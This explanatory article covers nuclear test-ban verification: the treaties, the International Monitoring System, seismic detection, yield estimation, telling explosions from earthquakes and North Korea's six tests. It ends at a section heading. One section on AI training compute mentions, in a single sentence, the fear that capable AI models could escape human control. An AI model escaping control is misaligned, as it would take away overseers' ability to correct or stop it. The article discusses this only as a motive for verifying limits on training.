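# Nuclear monitoring and verification: detecting secret tests, tracing supply chains, and what carries over to AI training compute

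## What nuclear verification must establish, and who does it

Nuclear verification means checking whether states keep their agreements on nuclear weapons. People in the field distinguish it from monitoring, which means collecting data on what a state does, for example with a seismometer or a camera over a uranium store. In verification, officials use this data, the state's own declarations and inspectors' findings to decide whether the state is following the rules. Most of these rules come from two treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most states from having nuclear weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which is not yet in force, forbids nuclear explosions.

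### Fission and the material for a bomb

A bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three neutrons. If more than one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the reaction grows exponentially. In the simple case where the number of fissions doubles at each step, about 2.4 × 10^24 nuclei have split after 80 doublings, which is close to a kilogram of uranium. Each step in a bomb lasts around ten nanoseconds, so this takes less than a microsecond. It releases roughly as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. Experts give the yield of any nuclear explosion as the mass of TNT that would release the same energy, in tons or kilotons.

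Natural uranium cannot do this because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons but cannot keep a chain reaction going by itself. Most power reactors can run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235 because they slow the neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. A bomb blows itself apart too quickly to rely on slow neutrons, so it needs a much higher share of uranium-235. Raising that share is called enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards, and weapon designers generally want about 90%.

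The alternative is plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 captures neutrons, and which chemists must then separate from the spent fuel. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the main fissile materials (those able to sustain a chain reaction) used in weapons. No state can make useful amounts of either without substantial industrial facilities.

A state that has the fissile material still has to know that its design works. Even states that already have nuclear weapons cannot be fully confident in a new model without a test, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025). How much a test matters depends on the design. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, because the mechanism, which fired one piece of uranium into another, was simple. It tested the more complex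 plutonium design in New Mexico in July 1945 before using it. So a test ban does little to stop a state from building a crude first weapon, and controls on fissile material are the main way to prevent that. The ban does more to constrain states that want smaller warheads or hydrogen bombs.

### Two treaties, one of them not in force

Those controls rest on the NPT, in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), all of which had tested before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are the accounting, sensors and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If inspectors find something wrong, the IAEA's board of member states can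 declare a breach and send the case to the UN Security Council.

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water after protests over their effects on health and the environment, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers continued testing underground. The CTBT, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, also bans underground tests. Its first article, in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and sets no minimum yield. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five NPT weapon states all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, which in principle includes explosions far too small for distant sensors to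 detect.

Tonga became the latest state to ratify the CTBT on 7 July 2026. The CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) put the totals at 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Although that is nearly every country in the world, the treaty takes effect only once all 44 states on a fixed list of holders of nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed (CTBTO, 2026).

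The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, by 51 to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Moscow cited the American failure to ratify as its reason.

States have mostly behaved as if the ban applied. The CTBTO counts more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996 and only ten occasions since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has carried out the only tests of this century. But in late 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does the testing, and that nobody could tell whether the president meant explosions or missile flights. Later remarks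 by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

Russia made its own threat in the same months. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that they expected other nations to follow any American test with their own and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has not carried out an explosive test since 1992. By October 2026 the administration was also pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

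### The sensors and their owners

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already exists, formally as a preparatory commission in Vienna with nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. It runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide sensor network whose make-up the treaty specifies. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* lists 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries.

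| Part of the IMS | Number | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Shock waves through the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | The same, as a supplement |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound waves through the ocean |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Radioactive substances in station samples |

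The primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously. Analysts request data from the auxiliary stations when they need more detail on an event the primary network has already detected. By July 2026, the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities as meeting its technical requirements. It certified another on 5 October, an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. If nothing else has changed, the total is now 308.

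Keeping the stations running may be the harder job. Each must be online at least 98% of the time, and in August 2026 the European Union said it was concerned about the organisation's frozen budget and asked states to pay their arrears, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

Host states own and operate the network's stations under the authority of the CTBTO's secretariat, so a state that wanted to cheat might be running the sensors nearest to its own test site. The CTBTO therefore authenticates and encrypts the data, fits stations with intrusion detectors and sends everything over a dedicated communications network. A large enough explosion is also harder for one state to hide because it registers in many countries at once.

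States also have national technical means, their own monitoring tools such as satellites and private sensor networks. The American ones belong largely to the Air Force Technical Applications Center. They include satellite detectors for the flash, radio pulse and radiation of an explosion in the air or in space. The IMS has no such satellite detectors. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the US government, judged these means superior to the IMS, partly because the United States can focus them on the countries it is worried about. Their drawback is secrecy, because a government that cannot show its evidence has trouble persuading others. The council valued the IMS as a common baseline for such cases. Article IV of the treaty allows states to use national means, forbids others to interfere with them, and accepts their data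 as grounds for requesting an inspection. Thousands of civilian earthquake stations provide a third source of data, which is open to anyone.

### Four tasks, and who has the last word

Monitoring a test ban involves four tasks, which the National Research Council keeps apart:

- **Detection** is concluding that an event has occurred at all.
- **Location** is working out where it was.
- **Identification** is telling an explosion from an earthquake or some other natural event. Seismologists also call this discrimination.
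- **Attribution** is establishing who was responsible. The council groups it with estimating the yield and deciding whether the explosion was nuclear.

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, the usual optical sign of a nuclear explosion in the air. Analysts still argue over whether it was a test and, if so, whose. When an explosion occurs under a state's own territory, attribution is nearly automatic and identification is the hard part. In October 2025 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, stated that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). Four months later he said more carefully that the system can identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes or more (CTBTO, 2026). He was commenting on two tiny seismic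 events in China in 2020, which the IMS had detected and located but could not identify because the data were too thin.

The CTBTO detects and locates events. Its International Data Centre issues bulletins of these events, along with a version that leaves out those it can say with high confidence look like earthquakes. It can also give a state technical advice on request. The treaty leaves it to member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion and who was responsible. Under the NPT, by contrast, the IAEA's own inspectors and board reach conclusions about a country.

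A state that suspects a violation will be able to demand an explanation, which the other state must give within 48 hours, and to request an on-site inspection, but only once the treaty is in force. The CTBTO holds that "final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground", according to a release published by Scoop as *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025).

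So two well-informed parties can disagree about the same record, and nobody can settle the matter. IPPNW wrote in September 2026 that all signatories comply with the treaty. The Arms Control Association, which also supports the ban, used wording that fits the evidence better. It wrote only that no state is "openly" violating the treaty, and described the American accusations against China and Russia as unconfirmed.

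### False alarms, misses and deterrence

A verification system can raise a false alarm, finding a violation where there was none, or it can miss a real violation. With a given set of sensors, analysts can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If they demand stronger evidence before calling an event suspicious, they accuse fewer innocent states but miss more real tests.

Because cheating is rare, even an accurate detection method can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a network records 10,000 earthquakes and one secret test in a year, and that its analysts flag 95% of tests and wrongly flag 1% of earthquakes. They will raise about 100 false alarms, so any event they flag has less than a 1% chance of being the test. Analysts therefore work in stages, quickly screening every event and then studying the few that remain more closely. False alarms also use up inspectors'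 time and goodwill, and a state that has faced several baseless charges can more easily dismiss a sound one. The treaty obliges states to refrain from "unfounded or abusive" inspection requests.

No system eliminates both errors, and none has to. The National Research Council describes the aim of monitoring as putting potential violators at risk of detection. That risk can be enough to deter them. Let G be what a state gains from a test that stays secret, L what it loses if others find out, and p the chance that they do. Cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means p must be below G / (G + L). If L is four times G, a 20% chance of detection leaves the state with no expected gain from testing.

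Repeated testing further raises the risk of detection. A state that needs five tests, each with a 30% chance of detection, has an 83% chance of being detected at least once. This assumes the five chances are independent. The actual risk is probably lower, because a concealment method that works once may well work again.

The argument also depends on L, which sensors can't provide. The IMS detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but North Korea expected to be detected, announced the tests itself and accepted the sanctions. Detection deters a state only if the state has something to lose from being caught and other governments act on what they learn.

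### Training compute

Proposals to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models raise the same verification problem. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI chips are processors built for these calculations, and the data centres used for training house thousands of them, with the power and cooling they need. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that rate, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

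Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Some researchers and officials fear that the most capable models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape human control, and they want states to agree on limits to training. A government that restricts its own companies while a rival's companies continue gains little safety and falls behind, so it has good reason to refuse any limit unless it can check that the rival is complying.

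## Detecting and sizing an underground explosion

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises and crushes the rock around it. A tiny fraction of its energy leaves the site as seismic waves, which are usually the first evidence to reach other countries. P-waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S-waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at about 60% of the speed of P-waves. Surface waves travel along the ground and arrive last. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so it produces strong P-waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which puts more of the energy into S-waves and surface waves.

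P-waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from the source, so Western stations could monitor Soviet tests from outside the country. Stations within about 1,600 km record regional waves, which keep more of their high frequencies, but varied rock in the crust and uppermost mantle distorts them. For explosions below a kiloton, the National Research Council says distant stations can often detect an event but probably can't identify it. Analysts then need regional records.

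### Picking a signal out of the noise

Wind, ocean waves and traffic keep the ground moving slightly all the time. Software at the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna has to detect other signals against this background. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe the procedure. The software takes the data from each primary seismic station in ten-minute blocks, repairs gaps and spikes, and filters the record into several frequency bands. In each band it then computes two running averages of the size of the ground motion, a short-term one over about one second and a long-term one over about 60 seconds.

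In steady noise, the ratio of the short-term average to the long-term average stays near 1. When a P-wave arrives, the short-term average jumps while the long-term average hardly moves. The software flags a detection once the ratio passes a set threshold, typically 3.5 to 6 on the vertical channel of a single station, depending on the frequency band. A lower threshold would catch weaker signals but also more bursts of noise. The method works on a signal of any shape, so it needs no prior knowledge of the source, but it also makes no use of the information in the shape.

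Thirty of the 50 primary stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area that may be a few kilometres across or much larger. A wave from a given direction reaches the sensors at slightly different times. Software shifts the sensors' records to cancel those delays and then adds the records together, which makes the signal N times larger for N sensors. Noise that varies independently from sensor to sensor partly cancels, so its typical size grows only by a factor of √N, and the signal-to-noise ratio improves by √N.

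With 16 sensors, the gain is at most a factor of 4. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that real arrays fall short of this, because neighbouring sensors share some of their noise and the signal changes a little as it crosses the array. Doubling the gain takes four times as many sensors. The large Norwegian array completed in 1970 had 22 clusters of six short-period sensors across 110 km, so its gain was at most a factor of about 11.5. The American agency paying for it cut it back in 1976. According to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, the staff then designed a much smaller array for the high frequencies of regional waves. It opened in 1985 and became the model for arrays in many other countries.

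An array also shows where a wave came from. The software tries many combinations of delays, each suited to one direction and speed, and keeps the one with the highest ratio. Waves from a distant source arrive steeply from below and cross the array at an apparent speed of 11 km per second or more. Regional P-waves cross at roughly 5.7 to 11 km per second and S-waves at 2.9 to 5.7. The software treats anything slower as noise.

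### From arrivals to an event on the map

A good station may record hundreds of signals a day, many of them from nearby quarries or small tremors. The next task, called association, is to find which arrivals at different stations came from the same source. The software searches for a single place and time of origin that would explain several arrivals.

A single station can roughly estimate where a seismic source is. If P-waves travel at 6 km per second and S-waves at 3.6, each second between their arrivals means another 9 km of distance, so a gap of 30 seconds puts the source about 270 km away. An array can also measure the direction the waves came from, and the distance and direction together give an approximate location.

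Several stations do much better. The unknowns are latitude, longitude, depth and the time of the event. Starting from a trial location, the software predicts when the waves should have reached each station. It then adjusts the location to make this sum as small as possible:

sum of [(observed arrival time − predicted arrival time) / expected error]²

The sum can include directions and apparent speeds in the same way. The software repeats the adjustment until the location moves by less than half a kilometre and the time by less than half a second. The expected error covers mistakes in reading the arrival and in the model of how fast waves travel through the Earth. The result is an ellipse that should contain the source with 90% confidence. Its size matters because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square km, equivalent to a circle about 18 km in radius. *A new era of nuclear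 test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014) reports an area of about 180 square km for North Korea's 2013 test.

The data centre also uses a points system to keep chance coincidences out of its bulletins. A P-wave at a primary array earns 1.0 point for its arrival time, 0.4 for its direction and 0.4 for its apparent speed. An event needs 3.55 points to enter the automatic lists, so two arrays are enough, with a combined 3.6. The Reviewed Event Bulletin, which human analysts check, requires 4.6, so an event normally has to register at three primary stations. The rule also excludes real events recorded at only one or two stations.

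Automatic lists come out about one, three and six hours after the event. Analysts then correct them and add events the software missed. In 2012 the centre aimed to finish the reviewed bulletin within ten days, and planned to cut this to two days once the treaty is in force. It can work faster when the case is obvious. Member states had the first location and magnitude of North Korea's 2013 test in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced it.

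### Matching a weak signal to an earlier one

Two explosions at nearly the same place send their waves to a given station along nearly the same path. The two records then look alike in detail, even if one explosion was far weaker. Waveform cross-correlation uses this likeness. An analyst takes a clean record of an earlier "master" event as a template, and software slides it along the new data. At each position it computes

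C = Σ(x × y) / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where x stands for the template's values and y for those of the new record. C is 1 when the shapes match exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying y by any positive number leaves C unchanged, so a faint copy would score as high as a strong one if there were no noise. In computer-generated random noise, Kitov writes, the method can find a signal with a tenth of the noise's amplitude. Real noise is harder, especially after a large earthquake, when it consists of many similar-looking signals.

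Waveform cross correlation lowers the detection threshold at North Korea's test site to between magnitude 2.5 and 3.0, according to *Waveform cross correlation for seismic monitoring of underground nuclear explosions. Part I* (2013). The method later detected a magnitude 2.1 event that followed the test of 9 September 2016, using only two arrays, one in Russia and one in South Korea (*Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016)). The test had a magnitude of 5.1, so its waves were about a thousand times larger than those of the later event.

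These gains require a master event within several kilometres of the new event for regional records, or within some tens of kilometres for distant stations. At old test sites, past explosions serve as master events. If a state tests somewhere new, in a region with few recorded earthquakes or blasts, analysts have no master event to compare the test with.

More sensitive detection also gives analysts more events to check. Kitov reran the data for 21 to 23 June 2020 for an area around Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, using 76 master events. The software listed 30 events where the reviewed bulletin had one. No analyst had checked these events, and their times and locations suggested that most were mine blasts or other industrial activity.

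### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists express the size of an event as a body-wave magnitude, mb. They measure the amplitude A of the ground motion in the first seconds of the P-wave and its period T, and compute

mb = log(A/T) + a correction for distance and depth

with logarithms to base 10. They then average the result over all the stations that recorded the event. One unit of magnitude is a factor of ten in amplitude.

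To convert this to yield they need explosions whose yields they already know. For hard rock in regions where P-waves travel efficiently, the National Research Council gives

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. For 1 kiloton, log Y is zero and the magnitude is 4.45. For 500 tons, log 0.5 is −0.30, and the magnitude is 4.45 − 0.23, or about 4.22.

The factor is 0.75 because states have buried larger devices deeper to keep the radioactivity in, and the greater pressure there weakens the signal. At a fixed depth, the amplitude would grow in proportion to the yield and the factor would be 1. Very small tests are unlikely to be as shallow as the 0.75 rule would imply, so the council uses a factor of 1 for magnitudes below 4. With that factor, a 500-ton explosion would have a magnitude of 4.15.

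Geology mostly changes the constant. The mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs P-waves, while the older, colder rock under eastern Kazakhstan lets them through. The same magnitude therefore means very different yields:

| Test site | Constant | mb of 1 kiloton | mb of 500 tons | Yield if mb is 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Kazakhstan, Lop Nur, northern India | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.22 | 5.4 kt |
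| Novaya Zemlya (Russian Arctic) | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.07 | 8.6 kt |
| Nevada | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.82 | 18.5 kt |

The rock around the device also affects the signal. Hard rock, salt and rock below the water table differ by only about 0.1 units once analysts have corrected for the path. Dry, porous ground weakens the signal much more, because its collapsing pores absorb energy. In the model used in *Estimating Explosion Yields using Moment Tensor Solutions and Seismic Moment* (Pasyanos, 2021), an explosion in loose sediment with 30% gas-filled pores produces only a tenth of the seismic moment (a measure of a source's strength) that it would in the same sediment with 1%. *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (Hafemeister, 2007) cites a 2002 National Academy of Sciences finding of similar size. Depending on the ground, the true yield could be ten times higher or ten times lower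 than the hard-rock figure.

This is why nobody can safely apply one test site's formula at another. At a calibrated site, yields estimated from mb are accurate to within a factor of about 1.45 at 95% confidence, according to a 1988 US congressional assessment that Pasyanos cites. His own method uses seismic moment and a physical model of the explosion, so in principle it works anywhere. On 18 Nevada explosions with announced yields, its typical error was a factor of 2.

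### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions of that size were easy to detect, so verifying compliance meant estimating their yield. During the Reagan administration the treaty remained unratified in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon recalls in an article collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

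The formulas show how the argument could arise. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons in eastern Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get 510 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American officials corrected for the difference between the sites, but for years they corrected too little, and their estimates for some Soviet tests were above 150 kilotons. The administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Some academic seismologists answered that the geology explained the high estimates.

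Even with the right constant, an uncertainty factor of 1.45 meant that a test of exactly 150 kilotons could appear to be anywhere from about 103 to 218 kilotons, so a single estimate of 200 was weak evidence of cheating. Estimates averaging 200 kilotons over a long series of tests would have been strong evidence, but only if the constant was right, because an error in the constant shifts every estimate in the same direction and averaging does not remove it.

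The Americans lacked an independently measured yield at the Soviet site until the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the device. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments timed how quickly the cable shortened. The speed of the shock gives the yield without any assumption about the mantle. Seismologists could then pair that yield with the magnitude from distant stations and check the constant for Kazakhstan.

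With the corrected constant, the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, with a new protocol that gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's tests above 50 kilotons. Seismologists had argued for the geological correction for years, and the remote data supported them, but governments agreed on a figure only after measurements were made at the site.

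### North Korea's six tests

North Korea has never released a measured yield that outsiders could use for calibration. The magnitudes and published ranges in this table come from *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, by Voytan, Lay and colleagues. The last column lists yields calculated from US Geological Survey (USGS) magnitudes using the formula they fitted to the site in 2019, mb = 4.13 + 0.9 log Y.

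| Test | mb (USGS) | mb (CTBTO) | Published yields (kt) | Yield from the site formula (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.5–2 | 1.5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1–10.5 | 4.3 |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7.5–32.5 | 12 |
| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 2–24.4 | 12 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3–115 | 20 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 30–300 | 258 |

Detecting the tests was easy. Auer and Prior report that 22 of the monitoring network's seismic stations recorded the 2006 test, 59 the 2009 test and 94 the 2013 test. The number rose as the explosions grew and more stations came into service.

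The yields are far less certain. Estimates for the September 2016 test differ by a factor of almost 40. One reason for the uncertainty is that the two agencies measure magnitude differently. For the 2017 test, the council's hard-rock formula gives about 290 kilotons at a magnitude of 6.3, but about 160 at the CTBTO's 6.1. Depth adds to the uncertainty because a large explosion at great depth can produce the same signal as a smaller one nearer the surface. North Korea tested in tunnels under mountains, probably much deeper than it needed to contain its smaller explosions.

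The relative sizes are more certain, because waves from each test travel the same path to a given station. In the study by Voytan and colleagues, all the usable high-frequency records of the 2006 test came from one very sensitive array in Australia. Using simple averages, the researchers found that the waves of the 2017 test were 9.3 times larger than those of 2006. When they compared only stations that had recorded both tests, the factor rose to 34.8.

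Their preferred yields range from 1.4 kilotons for the 2006 test to 250 kilotons for the 2017 test. The slope of 0.9 in their formula is closer to the fixed-depth value of 1 than to 0.75, which makes sense if North Korea did not bury its larger devices much deeper. These results depend on an assumed model of an explosion in granite. Uncertainty about the yield hardly affects whether a test violates a complete test ban, since the ban covers tests of any size. It matters more to governments trying to work out what kind of weapon North Korea has. A yield of 250 kilotons fits North Korea's claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 2017, but seismic data cannot confirm the design.

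### How small a test the network can detect

Published thresholds for the monitoring network use different units, so they look inconsistent until converted. The yields below are for explosions in close contact with hard rock. When a range covers a whole region or the world, the lower figure applies where seismic waves travel well and the higher one where they travel poorly.

| Basis | Area | mb | Yield (tons) |
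|---|---|---|---|
| Noise levels at the stations in 2013 | World average | 4.0 | 350–890 |
| National Research Council, primary stations in 2007 | Entire world | 3.8 | 220–560 |
| National Research Council, primary stations in 2007 | Asia, Europe, North Africa | 3.4 | 90–220 |
| CTBTO, February 2026 | Entire world | 3.75–4.15 | 500 |
| Cross-correlation with earlier tests | North Korea's test site | 2.5–3.0 | 11–35 |
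| National Research Council, four Nordic arrays | Novaya Zemlya | 2.0–2.5 | 5–15 |

The average of 4.0 is the size an event would need for its waves to stand out from the measured noise at three stations. The threshold is 3.9 in the northern hemisphere and 4.2 in the southern, where there are fewer stations. This calculation assumes a source that radiates like an earthquake. For an explosion, the average threshold falls by about 0.2, to 3.8, which matches the council's worldwide figure.

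The CTBTO's figure of 500 tons is close to the top of the council's worldwide range, which is 560 tons and applies where waves travel poorly. The CTBTO's figure is best read as the size of explosion the network can reliably detect almost anywhere. In much of Asia and Europe, the network should detect explosions well below that size. The CTBTO's Robert Floyd said in April 2026 that the organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tons, according to the news outlet Rudaw.

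There is also some evidence that the council's regional figures overstate how many small events reach the bulletin. For the area around Lop Nur, Kitov compared the number of events at each magnitude with the number expected from the count of larger events. The bulletin began to miss events below about magnitude 4.0, compared with the 3.4 that the council gives for Asia. Stations may well record these smaller events, but software and analysts still have to assemble the recordings into events. Lowering the magnitude threshold by one unit also brings in about ten times as many events, from roughly 21 a day worldwide above magnitude 4 to 210 above magnitude 3.

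Monitoring works so much better at Novaya Zemlya because the area has few earthquakes and there are sensitive arrays nearby. Norwegian seismologists monitoring the site calculate, moment by moment, the largest explosion that the noise could hide. On 9 February 1998, that limit was about magnitude 1.8 for the four arrays together for most of the day. It rose to 3.1 for about ten minutes while waves from a distant earthquake passed through. A state cannot schedule a test for such a gap because nobody can predict the earthquake.

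At the National Research Council's thresholds, a test has a 90% chance of being detected. A state that wants to hide a test needs that chance to be much lower. The council estimates that cutting it to 10% means reducing the yield by a further factor of about 2.5. At Novaya Zemlya, that limits the yield to 2 to 6 tons, unless the state can also muffle the explosion.

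## Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes outwards in every direction at once, so the first P-wave motion is a push at every station, and an ideal explosion in uniform rock would produce no S-waves. Real explosions produce some because P-waves partly convert to S-waves at the surface and at boundaries between rock layers. An earthquake's slip along a fault instead pushes the ground outwards in some directions and pulls it inwards in others.

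The direction of the first motion would settle most cases if analysts could always read it, but noise hides it in weak records, and some earthquakes produce the same first motion as an explosion at distant stations. The P-waves that reach those stations leave the source steeply downwards, and in a thrust earthquake, where one block rides up over the other, they can all begin with a push. Analysts therefore rely more on the depth of the source, the relative sizes of different waves, and a reconstruction of the forces at the source.

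Analysts mostly use these tests to rule out explosions. *Investigation of Full Moment Tensor Solutions for Earthquakes and Announced Nuclear Tests* defines event screening as rejecting the hypothesis that a single explosion caused the event, so an event that isn't screened out may still be an earthquake.

### Depth and surface waves

Depth is the simplest test. If an event is definitely deeper than 10 km, the National Research Council considers it unlikely to be an explosion, because no state has buried a device anywhere near that deep. Analysts can measure depth from the delay between the direct P-wave and an echo that travels up from the source and bounces off the surface before reaching the station. In rock where P-waves travel at 6 km per second, the echo from a source 20 km down arrives about 7 seconds after the direct wave. For a source 600 metres down, the delay is only 0.2 seconds,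 and the two waves merge. In small events, the echo is often too faint to see. Analysts then need a station close to the source, because arrival times at distant stations can fit different depths about equally well if the estimated time of the event is adjusted to match. A shallow depth doesn't show that an event was an explosion, since many earthquakes are shallow too.

The second test, mb:Ms, compares the body-wave magnitude, mb, with the surface-wave magnitude, Ms. Seismologists measure mb from waves with a period of about one second and Ms from waves with a period of about 20 seconds. An explosion is over in a fraction of a second and starts from a small volume of rock, so it produces little long-period motion. Slip on a fault takes longer and covers a larger area, so a shallow earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb.

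The mb:Ms test works well at long range for large events, but the surface waves of small ones are hard to detect above the noise. The test screens out only about 40% of events as earthquakes, according to *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, a 2025 presentation by the British government seismologists Ogden, Selby and colleagues. The presentation adds that shallow thrust earthquakes can look like explosions both on this test and in their first motions.

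### P-waves against S-waves

For smaller events, analysts compare the heights of the P- and S-waves at regional stations. Explosions produce few high-frequency S-waves, so their P/S ratio is high. William Walter and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory use the ratio at distances of about 200 to 1,500 km. The ratio separated all six North Korean tests from natural earthquakes in the region, according to the Seismological Society of America (2018). One or two nearby stations can be enough, and the National Research Council cites cases in which the method identified explosions of a few tons.

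The P/S ratio depends heavily on frequency and on the path the waves take. In Central Asia it separated explosions from earthquakes above 4 Hz but did so poorly below, and high frequencies fade with distance. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs the country's large array, found almost no S-wave energy above 4 Hz from Russian tests about 2,200 km away. NORSAR's *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region* (1998) also describes two sensors less than 30 km apart that recorded the same nuclear explosion with P/S ratios differing by a factor of 4. A difference that large between two events at a single station may therefore reflect only the rock the waves passed through.

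In tectonically active areas such as the Middle East, the crust weakens S-waves more than P-waves, so an earthquake can have a P-to-S ratio like an explosion's. Analysts can correct for this after studying many known earthquakes in the area, but they need a larger event to be sure. Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* that even when seismometers are within about 50 to 150 km, earthquakes below magnitude 3 are hard to tell from mine blasts, particularly at frequencies below 10 Hz.

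### Reconstructing the forces

A moment tensor describes the forces at the source with a symmetric 3 × 3 table of numbers, six of them independent. The three diagonal numbers, Mxx, Myy and Mzz, stand for pushes or pulls along the three axes, and the other three for shearing. An ideal explosion has three equal positive diagonal numbers and no shearing. For pure slip on a fault, which seismologists call a double couple, the diagonal numbers add up to zero because the rock changes shape but not volume. The average

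(Mxx + Myy + Mzz) / 3

is therefore positive for an explosion, zero for pure slip and negative for a collapse.

To find the six numbers, analysts calculate the ground motion each component would produce at each station, then look for the combination that best matches the records. Ogden and colleagues did this for North Korea's six tests and for five earthquakes in the region with magnitudes of about 3.4 to 3.8. Expansion made up at least half of the solution for every test, while the earthquakes were mostly double couples.

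A third kind of event was harder to identify. About eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test, stations recorded another event at nearly the same place, which seismologists think was the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion. The best solution was a closing crack, with a decrease in volume, as expected for a collapse. But when the British team filtered the same records to a slightly higher frequency band, the best solution was an explosion, with a worse but still plausible fit. When they used the timing corrections from the test itself, the solution was mostly a double couple, with a poor fit.

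Part of the difficulty is that all nuclear tests take place less than 5 km deep. At those depths, two of the six numbers that describe a seismic source produce almost no surface waves, and analysts cannot use these waves to tell vertical expansion from horizontal expansion. They can add P-waves to narrow down the answer, but only if the event is large enough for instruments to record them clearly.

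### What the 99% figure means

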